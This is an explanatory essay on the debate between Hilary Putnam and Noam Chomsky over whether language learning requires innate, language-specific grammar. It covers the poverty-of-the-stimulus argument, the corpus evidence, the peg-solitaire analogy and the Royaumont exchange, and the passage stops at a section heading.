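# Hilary Putnam and Noam Chomsky on whether language learning needs innate grammar

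## What Chomsky said is innate, and why

Noam Chomsky (born 1928) is the American linguist who did most to turn the study of grammar into a study of the mind. Hilary Putnam (1926–2016) was an American philosopher who taught for most of his career at Harvard. They disagreed about how children learn their first language. In 1967 Putnam published a paper against what he called the innateness hypothesis, which he understood as Chomsky's claim that the human brain has specific features of language built in at birth. Chomsky replied in *Language and Mind* (1968), and both men wrote for a 1980 volume that grew out of a debate at Royaumont, near Paris. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Noam Chomsky*, Chomsky's view is that language matures in a child much as the organs of the body do, and that the child's surroundings determine the details.

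Chomsky and Putnam both thought that something is innate. A creature with no built-in way of learning from what it hears would learn nothing. They disagreed about whether any of what is innate is specific to language, meaning that it serves only for acquiring or processing language. Chomsky said that some of it is. Putnam held that nobody had shown the need for anything beyond "general multipurpose learning strategies", innate ways of learning that a person uses for many tasks. Chomsky said the question was empirical and complained that Putnam had offered no evidence for his side.

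In *Innateness and Language*, the philosopher Dupre uses the same distinction to define nativism about language. On this account, a trait is innate to the extent that the learner's interactions with the environment do not explain its structure. A nativist about language must also hold that the explanation lies in a system dedicated to language. The psychologist Michael Tomasello credits children with substantial innate abilities to spot patterns, read other people's intentions and cooperate with them, but he counts as an opponent of nativism because none of these abilities is specific to language.

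### How a child picks a grammar

Chomsky used "grammar" to mean a generative grammar, an explicit system of rules that fixes the form and meaning of a potentially infinite number of sentences. He argued that speakers have such a system in their heads, though they cannot recite it, and that they build it in a few years from speech full of slips and fragments. They also end up with nearly the same grammar as their neighbours, despite differences in intelligence and in the speech they hear.

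In the mid-1960s Chomsky described how this could happen as a procedure:

1. The child takes in utterances, along with some information about which strings of words are not sentences, for example from adults' corrections.
2. The child considers only grammars that belong to a restricted class, which is innate.
3. The child works out what each of these grammars implies about the utterances and discards those that do not fit.
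4. Among the survivors, the child adopts the grammar that ranks highest on an innate scale, the weighting function.

None of this is conscious, and the model is an idealisation in which the whole choice happens at once.

A toy case shows what each step contributes. Suppose a girl has heard "the dog", "the old dog" and "the old grey dog". She once tried "dog the old", and her father corrected her. She has three candidate grammars for such phrases:

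- **Grammar A:** "the", a noun and any number of adjectives, in any order.
- **Grammar B:** a list of three patterns: "the" + noun; "the" + adjective + noun; "the" + adjective + adjective + noun.
- **Grammar C:** "the", then any number of adjectives, then a noun.

Grammar A allows all three phrases that she heard, but it also allows "dog the old", so the correction eliminates it. B and C both fit the phrases and the correction. B takes nine symbols to write and C takes three, provided the notation has a compact way to write "any number of adjectives". If the weighting function ranks shorter grammars higher, the girl adopts C. She now accepts "the big old grey dog", which she has never heard and which B would rule out.

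Chomsky denied that the weighting function was just a preference for simplicity, which any sensible learner might have. The length of a grammar depends on the notation, and choosing a notation amounts to a claim about which patterns children look for. His example was the English auxiliary, the group of small words and endings around a verb. Tense is obligatory, and it may be followed by a modal such as "may", then the perfect ("have"), then the progressive ("be ... -ing"). That makes eight possible patterns, which take twenty symbols to list. With brackets to mark optional items, a single rule with four symbols covers them all. Chomsky then made up a different set of patterns from the same elements, mostly by rotating their order. This set also takes twenty symbols to list, but brackets cannot shorten it. A theorist could easily invent a notation that reversed the result. Using brackets therefore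 means assuming that children expect optional items and do not expect rotations. On that assumption, a child who hears "yesterday John arrived" and "John arrived yesterday" will not conclude that "arrived yesterday John" is also English.

Chomsky also held that innate structure limits which languages are possible for humans. In his view, no human language could form questions by reversing the word order of a statement or by putting a marker in the exact middle of the sentence, even though such rules are easy to describe. He allowed that people might master such a system as a puzzle, but he thought they would not pick it up the way children pick up a language.

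Of the two innate ingredients, Chomsky expected more from narrowing the class of possible grammars than from refining how they are ranked. In his 1968 lectures, he called the conditions that every human language must meet "universal grammar" and attributed knowledge of them to the child. If the conditions are strict enough, very few possible grammars will fit even poor data. The child then only has to find out which of a fairly small set of possible languages the neighbours are speaking, rather than invent an intricate theory from scratch. A proposal about universal grammar has to be rich enough to explain how children get from what they hear to what they know, and loose enough to permit every language that people actually speak. Chomsky admitted that nobody had yet produced a proposal rich enough. This gave grounds for criticism to Putnam, who restated the model in 1967 and called it vague.

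As Dupre describes it, the theory that Chomsky and others developed around 1980 replaced the search through candidate grammars with fixed principles and a few open settings, such as whether a verb comes before or after its object. They still claimed that the child starts with knowledge specific to language.

### The poverty of the stimulus

The selection model describes how innate grammar would help. It does not show that a child could not manage without it. For that Chomsky relied on what he came to call the argument from the poverty of the stimulus: children end up knowing things about their language that what they heard could not have taught them. Dupre lays the argument out in general form, and it is easiest to follow with Chomsky's best-known example filled in:

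1. English-speaking children come to know how to form yes-or-no questions. From "The man who is tall is in the room" they get "Is the man who is tall in the room?", never "Is the man who tall is in the room?"
2. What they have to go on is a limited set of utterances, perhaps with clues from the situation.
3. They bring general learning mechanisms to it, such as statistical inference.
4. Those mechanisms, working on those utterances, could not produce this knowledge. So something else that is innate must contribute.
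5. That something else is specific to language.

The conclusion is that children have innate equipment specifically for language. Premises 1 to 4, if true, establish only that learning needs some further innate guidance, so the claim that this guidance is specific to language depends entirely on premise 5.

Most of the evidence available to a child does not help the child choose between two rules for turning a statement into a question. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front. The other moves the main auxiliary, the one that goes with the subject of the whole sentence.

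| Statement | Move the first auxiliary | Move the main auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| The man is tall. | Is the man tall? | Is the man tall? |
| The man who is tall is in the room. | Is the man who tall is in the room? | Is the man who is tall in the room? |

"The man is tall" has only one auxiliary, which is both the first and the main one, so the two rules produce the same question. A child could hear thousands of such questions without learning which rule produced them. The rules give different results only in sentences like the longer statement, where the first "is" belongs to the clause "who is tall", inside the subject, and the main "is" comes after the subject. Counting words will not locate the main auxiliary either, because a subject can be as long as the speaker likes ("the man who is taller than the man who is short"). To find it, a speaker has to know how words group into phrases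 and how those phrases nest. Chomsky generalised this into the principle of structure dependence, which is that grammatical rules refer to phrases and their nesting, not to word order alone.

He also thought the first-auxiliary rule was "simpler and more elementary", since a learner needs only a sense of word order to apply it. If so, a general learner should try it, and children should make the mistakes it produces. In 1987, Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama tested for these mistakes by giving children between three and six years old prompts such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy". None of the children moved the first auxiliary.

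Putnam's 1967 criticism predates this example, whose history Pullum and Scholz (2002) traced in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*. Chomsky remarked in 1965 that the question rule depends on structure, but he did not turn this into a full argument for innateness until 1971, and the sentences about the tall man come from a 1975 book. The phrase "poverty of the stimulus" first appeared in the linguistics literature in 1980. The earlier case relied on the more general considerations of poor data, uniform results and the intricacy of grammar.

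A believer in general learning can accept that children learn the rule and still refuse premise 4 or premise 5.

Those who reject premise 4 hold that general mechanisms are enough, either because children hear more useful evidence than Chomsky supposed or because the mechanisms are stronger than he supposed. His argument is vulnerable on the mechanisms because, as Dupre observes, he was not very explicit about what sort of learner he was arguing against. The example is a problem for a learner who prefers whatever rule is easiest to state in terms of word positions, but much less of a problem for one who already groups things into parts within parts, as people arguably do when they plan a meal or take in a scene.

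Someone who rejects premise 5 accepts that children need an innate push towards structure but denies that the push is only for language. Structure dependence is open to this objection because it might have counterparts elsewhere in the mind. Dupre thinks other cases are harder to explain away. English speakers readily turn "Selim will sell his car" into "What will Selim sell?", but nobody turns "Selim will sell his car and his bike" into "What will Selim sell his car and?" Children are usually assumed to hear only acceptable sentences, so no one tells them that this one is unacceptable, and it is difficult to think of a similar restriction outside language. (The assumption also rules out the corrections that Chomsky's early model allowed the child.) For cases of this general kind, Pullum and Scholz suggest that children might learn constructions piecemeal from examples and so never form a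 broad rule that would need restricting.

The burden of proof favours the nativist. One piece of knowledge that even one child acquires without adequate evidence would establish premise 4, so a critic has to answer every proposed example. Whether the most famous example is a real case depends on what children hear.

### How often children hear the deciding sentences

In the 1980 volume, Chomsky said that a person might go through "much or all of his life" without meeting the relevant evidence, but he gave no counts. Pullum and Scholz looked for such evidence in a collection of text from the *Wall Street Journal*. The fifteenth question they found was an example ("How fundamental are the changes these events portend?"), and about 1 percent of the questions were of this kind. Since newspapers are a poor guide to what young children hear, they also searched transcripts of adults talking to a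 two-year-old named Nina. One session contained three examples, including "Where's the other dolly that was in here?"

Pullum and Scholz then estimated how many deciding questions a child hears by the age of three. They used a figure from Betty Hart and Todd Risley, who had recorded the talk around 42 young children. Hart and Risley calculated that a child in a family on welfare hears about 10 million words by that age, the lowest figure for any group they studied. At four words per utterance, that is 2.5 million utterances. About 30 percent of these, or 750,000, are questions, and 1 percent of those, or 7,500, are deciding questions. Pullum and Scholz pointed out that even if that rate were ten times too high, the child would still hear 750, and nobody had explained why 750 would be too few.

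The estimated rate was more than ten times too high. Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, checked all 56 Nina transcripts and found that the session with three examples had the most.

| Child | Adult sentences | Questions | Deciding yes-or-no questions | Deciding questions with "what", "where" etc. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 46,499 | 20,651 | 0 | 14 |
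| Adam | 20,372 | 8,889 | 0 | 4 |

The kind of question in Chomsky's example never occurred in nearly 67,000 sentences. The other kind made up 0.068 percent of the questions Nina heard and 0.045 percent of those Adam heard, eighteen questions in all. Legate and Yang doubt that five of them decide between the rules. Pullum and Scholz had also wanted to count sentences like "If you don't need this, can I have it?", because the first auxiliary stays in place. Legate and Yang found only ten of these in the Nina transcripts, and a child who can hear where one clause ends and the next begins couldn't use them to decide between the rules anyway.

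Deciding questions are rare, but children do hear them. With Nina's rate in place of the newspaper's, Pullum and Scholz's calculation still gives about 500 by the age of three, and Adam's rate gives about 340. Legate and Yang tried to judge whether that is enough by comparing it with the evidence for another rule, that English sentences need subjects. English-speaking children stop leaving out subjects at around three, roughly the age of the youngest children Crain and Nakayama tested. They are thought to learn the rule from sentences with an empty "there", such as "There's a dog outside", which make up 1.2 percent of what adults say to children. Nina's fourteen deciding questions make up 0.03 percent of the sentences she heard, one-fortieth of the share for "there" sentences.

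This is the best attempt at a threshold on either side, but it is still weak support for premise 4. It assumes that two things children master at the same age need equally frequent evidence, even though one may be harder to learn than the other. It also assumes that children learn about questions only from the deciding questions. But children constantly hear ordinary sentences in which a string like "the man who is tall" behaves as a unit that can stand wherever "he" can, and a learner who had noticed this might never consider the first-auxiliary rule.

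Legate and Yang have a better argument that does not depend on counting. The first-auxiliary rule is only one of infinitely many wrong rules that fit the simple questions. A child might move the last auxiliary, or the one whose position in the sentence is a prime number. No amount of speech rules them all out, so any child who learns must favour some generalisations over others before hearing the evidence. Machine learning researchers call this preference an inductive bias, and Putnam's general strategies would have to include one. Experiments can test whether a bias that is not specific to language is enough. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) tests this with neural language models, networks that learn to predict words in text and have no language-specific constraints in their design.

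## Putnam's 1967 objections and Chomsky's first reply

Putnam (1967), in *The 'innateness hypothesis' and explanatory models in linguistics*, examined five considerations in favour of innate grammar. The first four were that all known languages share certain features, that children learn to talk with remarkable ease, that they don't seem to need reinforcement, such as rewards for getting it right, and that they learn whatever their intelligence. The fifth was the question of what else, apart from innate grammar, could explain the achievement. Putnam thought that "What else?" was no argument at all and that the other four considerations proved little. Chomsky answered him in the third lecture of *Language and Mind* and again in "Linguistics and Philosophy", a chapter he added to the book in 1972.

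### What all languages have in common

Putnam imagined Martians who have language but whose minds are otherwise as different from ours as possible. Unless their brains are vastly richer than ours, they cannot store every sentence separately. They will need a limited stock of basic forms and recursive rules, which apply to their own output, to produce endless sentences from a finite memory. If they find rote learning as hard as people do, they will probably also build their words from a short list of sounds. A human visitor should therefore expect to find much of Martian familiar, even though the two species share no inborn grammar.

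Putnam argued that most of the rest is easy to explain without innate grammar. Once a language has proper names, a noun phrase is any phrase that can take the place of a name, and a verb phrase is any phrase that combines with a noun phrase to form a sentence. Names are useful to any creature that cares about individuals. Phrase-structure rules, which build phrases out of smaller ones, are the simplest procedures for almost any computer, whether simplicity is measured by program size, running time or memory use. Chomsky had shown that such rules are not enough for human languages and had added transformations, but Putnam took these to be rules of abbreviation. For example, "John and Jim came home quickly" is short for "John came home quickly and Jim came home quickly".

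Chomsky replied that Putnam had underestimated what linguists claimed to have found. They had proposed a fixed set of sound features from which every language draws, along with conditions on how the rules of pronunciation apply and in what order. A poor memory might explain a short list of sounds, but not these features and conditions. Chomsky also said that a linguist can infer almost nothing about the other categories in a language from the presence of proper names.

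He also denied that any mathematical result made phrase-structure rules the simplest. The closest result was that a common type of phrase-structure grammar corresponds to non-deterministic push-down automata. These abstract machines store symbols in a stack, can read only the top one, and can guess their next move. Chomsky saw nothing especially natural about them. A finite-state machine, which has no stack, needs less memory and is arguably simpler.

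Transformations are not abbreviations either. In Chomsky's theory of the time, they turn a deep structure, which determines how the parts of a sentence relate, into a surface structure, which determines its spoken form. The result need not be shorter. For example, "Is the man tall?" has as many words as "The man is tall". To make his case, Putnam would have had to show that the best possible computing system takes in a string of words and works out both structures and the transformations between them, and nobody had yet raised the question of whether it does.

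Chomsky wins this exchange on the details. But the lack of a proof that transformations are simple does not prove that they are arbitrary. The universals on his list were also proposals about how to write grammars, and linguists later dropped several of them. Chomsky gave up deep structure in the 1990s. In "Linguistics and Philosophy" he said he would expect transformational grammar to have some more general basis in the mind, and denied only that Putnam had found it.

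The philosopher Horner points out in *Putnam's Complaint* that the Martian argument explains why any language needs a grammar, but not why human languages all have the same kind of grammar. Whether they do is still in dispute. Dupre reviews the evidence in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suggestive, But Inconclusive, Lines of Research into Nativism* (2026). Nicholas Evans and Stephen Levinson argued in 2009 that no feature is found in every language studied. In their view, even the grouping of words into phrases breaks down in Latin and in Australian languages such as Jiwarli, where words that belong together in meaning can stand far apart. Defenders of universal grammar answered that the phrases exist in the speaker's mind and that the spoken order hides them, which Evans and Levinson regarded as special pleading. Observed word orders can't offer much support for a universal if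 no word order could count against it.

Putnam next argued that even if the shared features are surprising, they might be a product of history. If language arose only once, every language today descends from the same ancestor, and features as useful as nouns, names and words like "all" and "some" would survive while much else changed. He added that Chomsky's theory requires a single origin anyway. If language had evolved separately in two populations, they would presumably have different innate grammars, and children from one would fail to learn the languages of the other, which doesn't happen.

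Chomsky answered that the common ancestry of languages does not help a child learn one. A child learning English hears only the speech around her and must work out the grammar from it. In his phrase, the language is "reinvented" each time a child learns it. He thought common descent mattered only because the surviving languages might be an unrepresentative sample of the possible ones, which could lead linguists to mistake accidents of history for laws and define universal grammar too narrowly.

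Chomsky's reply works only for features that children could not learn from the speech they hear. Children hear proper names constantly, so each generation can learn them from the last, and Putnam's explanation of such features is complete. For structure dependence, Chomsky must also claim that children cannot learn it from the speech they hear. This is the poverty of the stimulus argument, and it would be just as strong if English were the only language.

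The philosopher Stich (1978), in *Empiricism, Innateness, and Linguistic Universals*, separated the two issues more thoroughly. He disagreed with Putnam about learning, since he found the core of Chomsky's case against empiricist theories very persuasive. But he described a possible child whose innate equipment can produce seventeen families of grammars with nothing interesting in common. The child settles on a family by some arbitrary cue, such as whether the local word for a certain shade of red has more than one syllable. Such children would rely heavily on innate structure, but the languages they could learn would share no interesting universals.

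Innate equipment does not always produce a linguistic universal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, babies in English-speaking homes can tell apart two Hindi consonants that English-speaking adults cannot, and they lose this ability as they learn English.

Inferring innateness from universals is no safer. Stich cited Putnam's point that languages may share features because they descend from a common ancestor. He added that when several grammars fit a language equally well, linguists choose the one most like their grammars of other languages, and this choice can itself create a universal.

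### How easy language is to learn

Chomsky had written that young children master a language far more easily than adults do, from mere exposure over a short time. Putnam calculated that a college student with three hours of language classes a week gets 42 hours in a fourteen-week term and a little over 300 in four years. Teachers who used the direct method, in which the class speaks only the foreign language, estimated that 300 hours would make someone fluent in conversation. Putnam added another 300 hours for reading. After 600 hours, he said, any adult can speak and read the language with ease and has a far larger vocabulary than a small child.

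A child of four or five has had many times that. Two hours of talk a day, probably a low guess, comes to 3,650 hours by the fifth birthday. The child ends up with the better accent, but Putnam attributed this to the adult's existing speech habits.

Chomsky's 1968 reply did not address Putnam's arithmetic. Horner objects that an adult can use a first language as a model for the second, but a child has no earlier language to use. This is a good reason not to treat 600 hours as a measure of what general learning can do from scratch. It doesn't restore the argument from ease, because that argument itself rested on comparing children with adults.

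Dupre identifies a more basic fault in that argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Nobody has said how long a learner without innate grammar should take, so nobody can say that children are fast. The familiar contrast with music lessons, that all children learn to talk but few learn the lute, has a similar problem, because no parent can surround a child with lute music as thoroughly as with speech. Later work on age has not helped the argument much. Joshua Hartshorne, Joshua Tenenbaum and Steven Pinker found in 2018 that the ability to learn grammar does not drop sharply until about age seventeen. Many adults seem to master the grammar of a second language but far fewer master its sounds, which is roughly what Putnam said.

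Putnam dealt more briefly with the arguments about reinforcement and intelligence. He accepted that children may need no rewards to learn to talk, but he doubted that any learning needs them. The chess champion Capablanca, for example, learned the game by watching his father play. Putnam also suspected that learning grammar seems not to depend on intelligence only because of how "grammar" is defined. People differ greatly in vocabulary and in how well they follow complicated sentences. If those differences are excluded, "grammar" means whatever every normal adult learns, and it is true by definition that every normal adult learns it.

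Some evidence on whether language learning depends on general intelligence comes from Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli's study of a man named Christopher. His IQ scores ranged from 42 to 76, yet he had some command of more than a dozen languages. He could not learn an artificial language that broke the supposed constraints of universal grammar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elizabeth Bates replied that Christopher might simply have been unusually interested in languages and spent a lot of time on them. She also pointed out that his mental age was at least that of children who have already mastered their first language. By that standard, he had enough general intelligence to learn a language.

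### "What else could it be?"

Dupre considers ease of learning, universals and the evidence about intelligence suggestive but inconclusive, and rests the case for nativism on the poverty of the stimulus instead. Putnam would have recognised that argument. He thought the point about intelligence amounted to amazement at what everyone learns, followed by the question of what else could explain it. A theorist who argues from the poverty of the stimulus asks that question more carefully, about one piece of knowledge at a time.

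Putnam's objection concerns what general learning can do, and he made it with a puzzle called "jump". Pegs fill every hole of a board except the one in the centre. The player removes a peg by jumping another peg over it into an empty hole, and has to finish with a single peg in the centre. Putnam reckoned that a clever person could find a solution in eight or ten hours, and that a less clever one could get down to two pegs in the same time. He knew of no computer program that could manage even two pegs before running out of time and memory. He reasoned as follows:

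1. People solve puzzles like this one and discover mathematical theorems.
2. The solutions and theorems cannot be innate one by one. Evolution did not equip anyone with the answer to jump.
3. What is innate must therefore be strategies for finding such things, and all humans must have them.
4. Nobody knows what these strategies are like.
5. So nobody is entitled to say that they could not account for learning a language.

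He concluded that an appeal to innateness "only postpones the problem of learning".

Chomsky thought it plainly wrong to say that universal grammar only postpones the problem of how children learn a language. He argued that universal grammar solves the problem if children are born with it and is a false answer if they learn through general strategies instead, so in neither case does it postpone the problem.

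Putnam wanted an account of learning in general, which innate grammar would not provide. Chomsky wanted to explain one ability, so Putnam's remark that innateness only postpones the problem of learning fails as a criticism of Chomsky's project. The remark would also fail if it meant that someone must still explain how evolution produced an innate grammar. That is a real question, but a psychologist can find out what a child starts with without answering it.

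Chomsky's reply doesn't refute Putnam's fifth step. Chomsky said that nobody who had thought seriously about formalising inductive procedures would expect methods "of any generality" to construct a grammar. That was an informed judgement about the methods people had formalised by 1968, but Putnam was talking about methods that nobody understood yet. Chomsky also accused him of taking for granted that only general strategies are innate. Putnam's wording was more careful than that, but his ignorance argument counts against his own view too, because nobody can say that the strategies are enough for language without knowing what they can do.

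Horner objects that nearly all children arrive at the same grammar, while people differ markedly at puzzles and mathematics. Putnam had anticipated this objection, writing that everyone learns to recognise patterns and to drive a car. The amount of practice must also matter, since children spend years on language and perhaps an afternoon on a peg puzzle.

Horner also faults Putnam for explaining each fact separately. Putnam attributes universals to usefulness and common ancestry, and quick learning to long exposure, whereas innate grammar would explain them together. This objection would be stronger if the facts were well established and clearly belonged together. It is doubtful that children learn quickly in any definite sense, and Stich's imaginary child shows that innate learning and universals need not occur together.

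Chomsky proposed settling the matter by studying several human abilities. For each one, researchers would describe what a competent person knows, as a generative grammar does for language, and then work out what a learner must start with to acquire that knowledge. If the same learning strategies were enough in every case, there would be reason to think Putnam was right. If the innate structures differed from case to case, the mind would have separate faculties.

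The test is fair, but in 1968 nobody could run it, because only linguists had made any progress in describing what people know. Chomsky suggested people's grasp of three-dimensional space and of human action as further cases, and admitted that this was only a sketch of a research programme. He had looked at anthropologists' work on kinship systems and folk classifications and found nothing comparable to grammar, though he allowed that this might reflect ignorance about the rest of the mind. The test also requires a way to tell when two strategies are the same, and Putnam's own puzzle shows how hard that is.

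### How computers solved the peg puzzle

Jump is better known as peg solitaire, and Putnam's version is the "central game", played on a cross-shaped board with 33 holes. *Notes on solving and playing peg solitaire on a computer* (Bell, 2009) explains how to solve it. The simplest program tries one jump after another and backs up whenever it gets stuck. This is good enough for a triangular board with 15 holes, but it is much slower on the 33-hole board because many different orders of jumps lead to the same position, and the program repeats its search from that position each time.

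A program can avoid the repetition by storing the positions it has met. It can save more work by treating rotations and mirror images of a position as the same position. Because the final position is the starting position with pegs and holes swapped, calculations forwards from the start also work backwards from the end. Bell found that the central game has 40,861,647,040,079,968 solutions. With a list of 839,536 positions, a program can warn a player whenever a jump would make the game unwinnable.

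Part of this method is very general. Trying moves, backing up and remembering what one has tried will work on any puzzle with a finite set of positions and definite moves, given enough time and memory. Another part, swapping pegs and holes, is specific to solitaire.

In *Modelling and Solving English Peg Solitaire*, Jefferson, Miguel and colleagues combined general and special methods differently. They restated the puzzle as a set of constraints on 31 jumps and gave it to software that handles many kinds of constraint problems. Their first version recorded only the jumps, and the software ran out of memory before loading all the constraints. A version that also recorded which holes were full after each jump was far more compact, and it worked.

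They also spotted dead ends early by giving each hole a number, chosen so that for any three neighbouring holes in a line, the first two numbers add up to at least the third. A jump empties the first two holes and fills the third, so the total for the occupied holes can never rise. Once that total falls below the total for the final position, the player cannot win.

Someone applying Chomsky's test to peg solitaire and to finding a route on a map could conclude that both use the same strategy, since both involve searching through possible moves. They could just as well conclude that the strategies differ, since the numbered holes are no help with a map. The answer depends on how much detail they use to describe what the solver does, and Chomsky did not say how much to use.

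Some programs have been run on the puzzle with no knowledge of solitaire in their design. Planning programs search for a series of actions that leads from a given start to a given goal, and a 2008 contest for them included three versions of peg solitaire, according to the International Planning Competition's *IPC-2008 Domains*. Entrants had to submit their programs before seeing any of the problems, and could change them afterwards only to fix bugs (International Planning Competition, 2008). A program that solves solitaire under those rules is using a general strategy by any reasonable standard.

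Putnam's remark about computers is out of date, but this helps his argument, because in 1967 it would have been a mistake to conclude from the failure of existing programs that no general method could solve jump. The parallel with language is weaker. A solitaire program starts with the rules and the goal and can check at once whether it has succeeded, whereas a child has to discover the rules, and nobody can tell her when she has the right grammar.

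## The exchange published with the Royaumont debate

The Royaumont debate was between Chomsky and the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget (1896–1980), who studied how children's reasoning develops, not between Chomsky and Putnam. In *Reflections on Piaget*, the meeting's organiser, Piattelli-Palmarini (2019), dates it to 10–13 October 1975. The proceedings came out in 1980 as Piattelli-Palmarini's *Language and Learning*. Putnam's essay, "What Is Innate and Why", appears in the second part of the book, among comments on the debate. Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who had both spoken at the meeting, replied to the essay, and Putnam answered them in a rejoinder of about six pages. The second volume of Ned Block's *Readings in Philosophy of Psychology* reprints Putnam's essay with Chomsky's reply and Putnam's response.

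Piaget held that children inherit only the general working of intelligence and build everything else by acting on objects. He accepted that human language has a fixed core, but thought that "sensorimotor intelligence", which infants develop by handling things, was enough to produce it. Putnam differed from both Piaget and Chomsky because he doubted that anyone could explain grammar without starting from meaning and from what people do with language.

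The New York Review of Books reported in October 1980 that Putnam began by acknowledging the "great intellectual power" one senses in Chomsky's work, then said the individual arguments were not good. The reviewer thought many attentive readers would be unsure who had won.

### Whether grammar belongs to the language or the brain

Marras (1983), in a critical notice of *Language and Learning*, quotes Putnam's central claim that grammar is "a property of the language, not a property of the brain". Dechauffour, in *Going back to Royaumont*, reconstructs the reasoning behind it. Grammar determines which strings of words can be true or false, so the rules of syntax parallel the rules of meaning. Children learn syntax because they need it to say things and get things done, not because they are interested in sorting strings into grammatical and ungrammatical ones.

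The sentence about the tall man shows how this might work. To find out whether "The man who is tall is in the room" is true, a listener has to work out which man "the man who is tall" refers to and then check whether he is in the room. This requires treating those five words as a unit, so anyone who understands the sentence already has the grouping that the question rule needs.

Putnam's claim is plainly right in one sense. The rule that bishops move diagonally is a fact about chess, and a computer has to follow it as much as a person does. But one can accept this and still ask how players come to know the rules. A game might also have its rules because its players find them easy, and Chomsky thought something similar about grammar.

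Chomsky had already presented his best evidence against explaining grammar by meaning in his talk at the meeting, which the book prints as Chomsky (1980), *Initial States and Steady States*. English speakers say "We expect each other to win" but not "We expect John to like each other", even though the second sentence could sensibly mean that each of us expects John to like the others. Chomsky explained the difference with what he called the specified subject condition. Roughly, when a clause inside a sentence has its own subject, a rule operating from outside the clause can apply to that subject but to nothing else in the clause. In the second sentence, "John" is the subject of the inner clause, so the rule cannot link "we" to "each other".

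The condition applies even to unspoken subjects. "John seems to the men to like each other" is also ungrammatical, and there the listener understands John to be the unspoken subject of "like". Chomsky said that English without this condition would be "a perfectly fine language", usable for every purpose. He knew of no counterpart to the condition in any other area of thought, and he challenged anyone who believed in general mechanisms to derive it from one.

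This is a serious difficulty for Putnam, because the need to say things explains why a child would group words into phrases, but not why she would avoid a construction that would be useful and easy to understand. Pullum and Scholz's suggestion that children learn constructions piecemeal might help. Piecemeal learning would be a general learning strategy, but it would depend little on meaning.

Marras points out that Chomsky's condition, as stated, rules out "The men expect to like each other", which is good English. A defender could answer that the unspoken subject of "to like" is the men, so "each other" can refer back to that subject within the same clause. Whatever the right wording, someone still has to explain why the sentence about John is bad.

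### Why children do not move the first "is"

Since Chomsky thought that moving the first "is" looked like the simpler rule, he had to explain why children never try it. At the meeting, he answered that the notation of transformational grammar makes this rule hard to state. The first "is" is the one with no other "is" before it, and the notation does not allow rules to contain quantifiers, such as "no" and "every". The notation can easily express "the first 'is' after the subject". Chomsky proposed that this restriction was a fact about the mind and not just about linguists' habits.

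According to the editor's notes to Chomsky's talk, Putnam challenged this assumption about notation. He also argued in detail against the passage where Chomsky said that people can go through life without producing a sentence that shows which rule they use.

If Putnam was right about meaning, children don't need a special notation, because they already have the phrases. Seymour Papert, a mathematician and computer scientist who worked with Piaget, made a similar suggestion in a discussion at the meeting (Papert, 1980). He said infants already organise what they see into someone doing something, so a rule about subjects would be simpler for them than a rule about word order. Fodor warned against confusing the subject of a sentence with the person who says it. In "Give the apple to me", the speaker is "me" but the subject is an unspoken "you". Fodor was right, but Papert's suggestion doesn't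 depend on confusing the two.

Chomsky's better answer was that people see some things as parts within parts and others as plain sequences, so being able to do the first does not explain why they always do it when they form questions. He made much the same point to Piattelli-Palmarini in 2017, saying that if children pick up the idea of hierarchy from experience, they also pick up the idea of linear order, and more easily.

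Putnam can use meaning to break this tie, since a listener needs phrases to understand the sentence and does not need to know which "is" comes first. But a child could use phrases to understand the statement and still form the question by moving the first "is". Putnam must therefore also assume that children prefer rules built from units they already use. This preference could easily be a general one, not specific to language, but someone would have to show that children have it.

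### General intelligence, chimpanzees and livers

Putnam thought that creatures with quite different minds could learn the same language, but that they would have to follow the same rules to do what we do with it. His example was Washoe, a chimpanzee who was taught signs from American Sign Language. Dechauffour reports that Putnam used her to suggest that his view fitted evolutionary biology better than Chomsky's.

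The meeting had heard about another chimpanzee, Sarah, who used pieces of plastic as words. Her trainer, the psychologist David Premack, had taught her to add a plural piece to "is" in sentences like "apple banana is red" and to leave it out of "apple is red". This training was equally consistent with adding the piece whenever two words come before "is" and with adding it whenever the subject is plural. Premack then gave her "red apple ? fruit" and "orange grape ? fruit", each with two words before the gap. Sarah added the plural piece only in the second, so an animal with no human language faculty had not followed the rule about word positions.

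The chimpanzee Sarah may only have noticed that one phrase was about one thing and the other about two. This would fit Putnam's view that meaning guides the learner. But telling one fruit from two is much simpler than finding the main verb of a sentence whose subject contains another clause. If general intelligence explains how children manage that, humans must have much more of it than chimpanzees, or a different kind.

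Chomsky complained that nobody had said what general intelligence consists of, which left appeals to it too vague to be proved wrong. At the meeting he asked anyone who believed in "general developmental mechanisms" to describe one precisely enough to test. As an example, he cited Patrick Suppes of Stanford, who had worked out a theory of learning by statistical sampling. Suppes showed that such a learner could eventually arrive at a finite-state system, which produces a sentence symbol by symbol from left to right. These systems are too weak for human language, so the theory was wrong, but Chomsky praised it for being clear enough to be refuted.

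Chomsky also doubted that a general theory of learning would ever exist. Biologists have a theory of cells and study how particular organs grow, but they have no theory of organ growth in general. He expected the mind to be similar, with separate principles for language and for other abilities. When Piaget objected that innate grammar would make the evolution of language "inexplicable", Chomsky replied that it was merely unexplained. He said that nobody has explained in detail how the liver evolved either, but people don't conclude from this that children learn to have one.

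The comparison with the liver answers Piaget's objection well, and Putnam's as far as he relied on evolution, but it isn't evidence for innate grammar. Anatomists can see the liver, whereas the existence of a separate language organ is what's in dispute. Guy Cellérier, one of Piaget's collaborators, pointed out that gravity is universal but not innate, and that sickle-cell anaemia is innate but not universal. He added that genetics had given none of Chomsky's proposals the kind of support it had given the inheritance of sickle-cell anaemia.

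In 2007 Chomsky gave a different answer to the appeal to general mechanisms. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden had cited the view that people acquire language through some combination of mechanisms that evolved for more general purposes. Chomsky called this a "shot in the dark" and said that, if it were true, the combination would be universal grammar. Putnam had never denied universal grammar in that sense, since he always accepted that people have innate ways of learning. On this definition, showing that universal grammar exists does not show that any of it is specific to language.

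### Fodor's argument that nobody learns basic concepts

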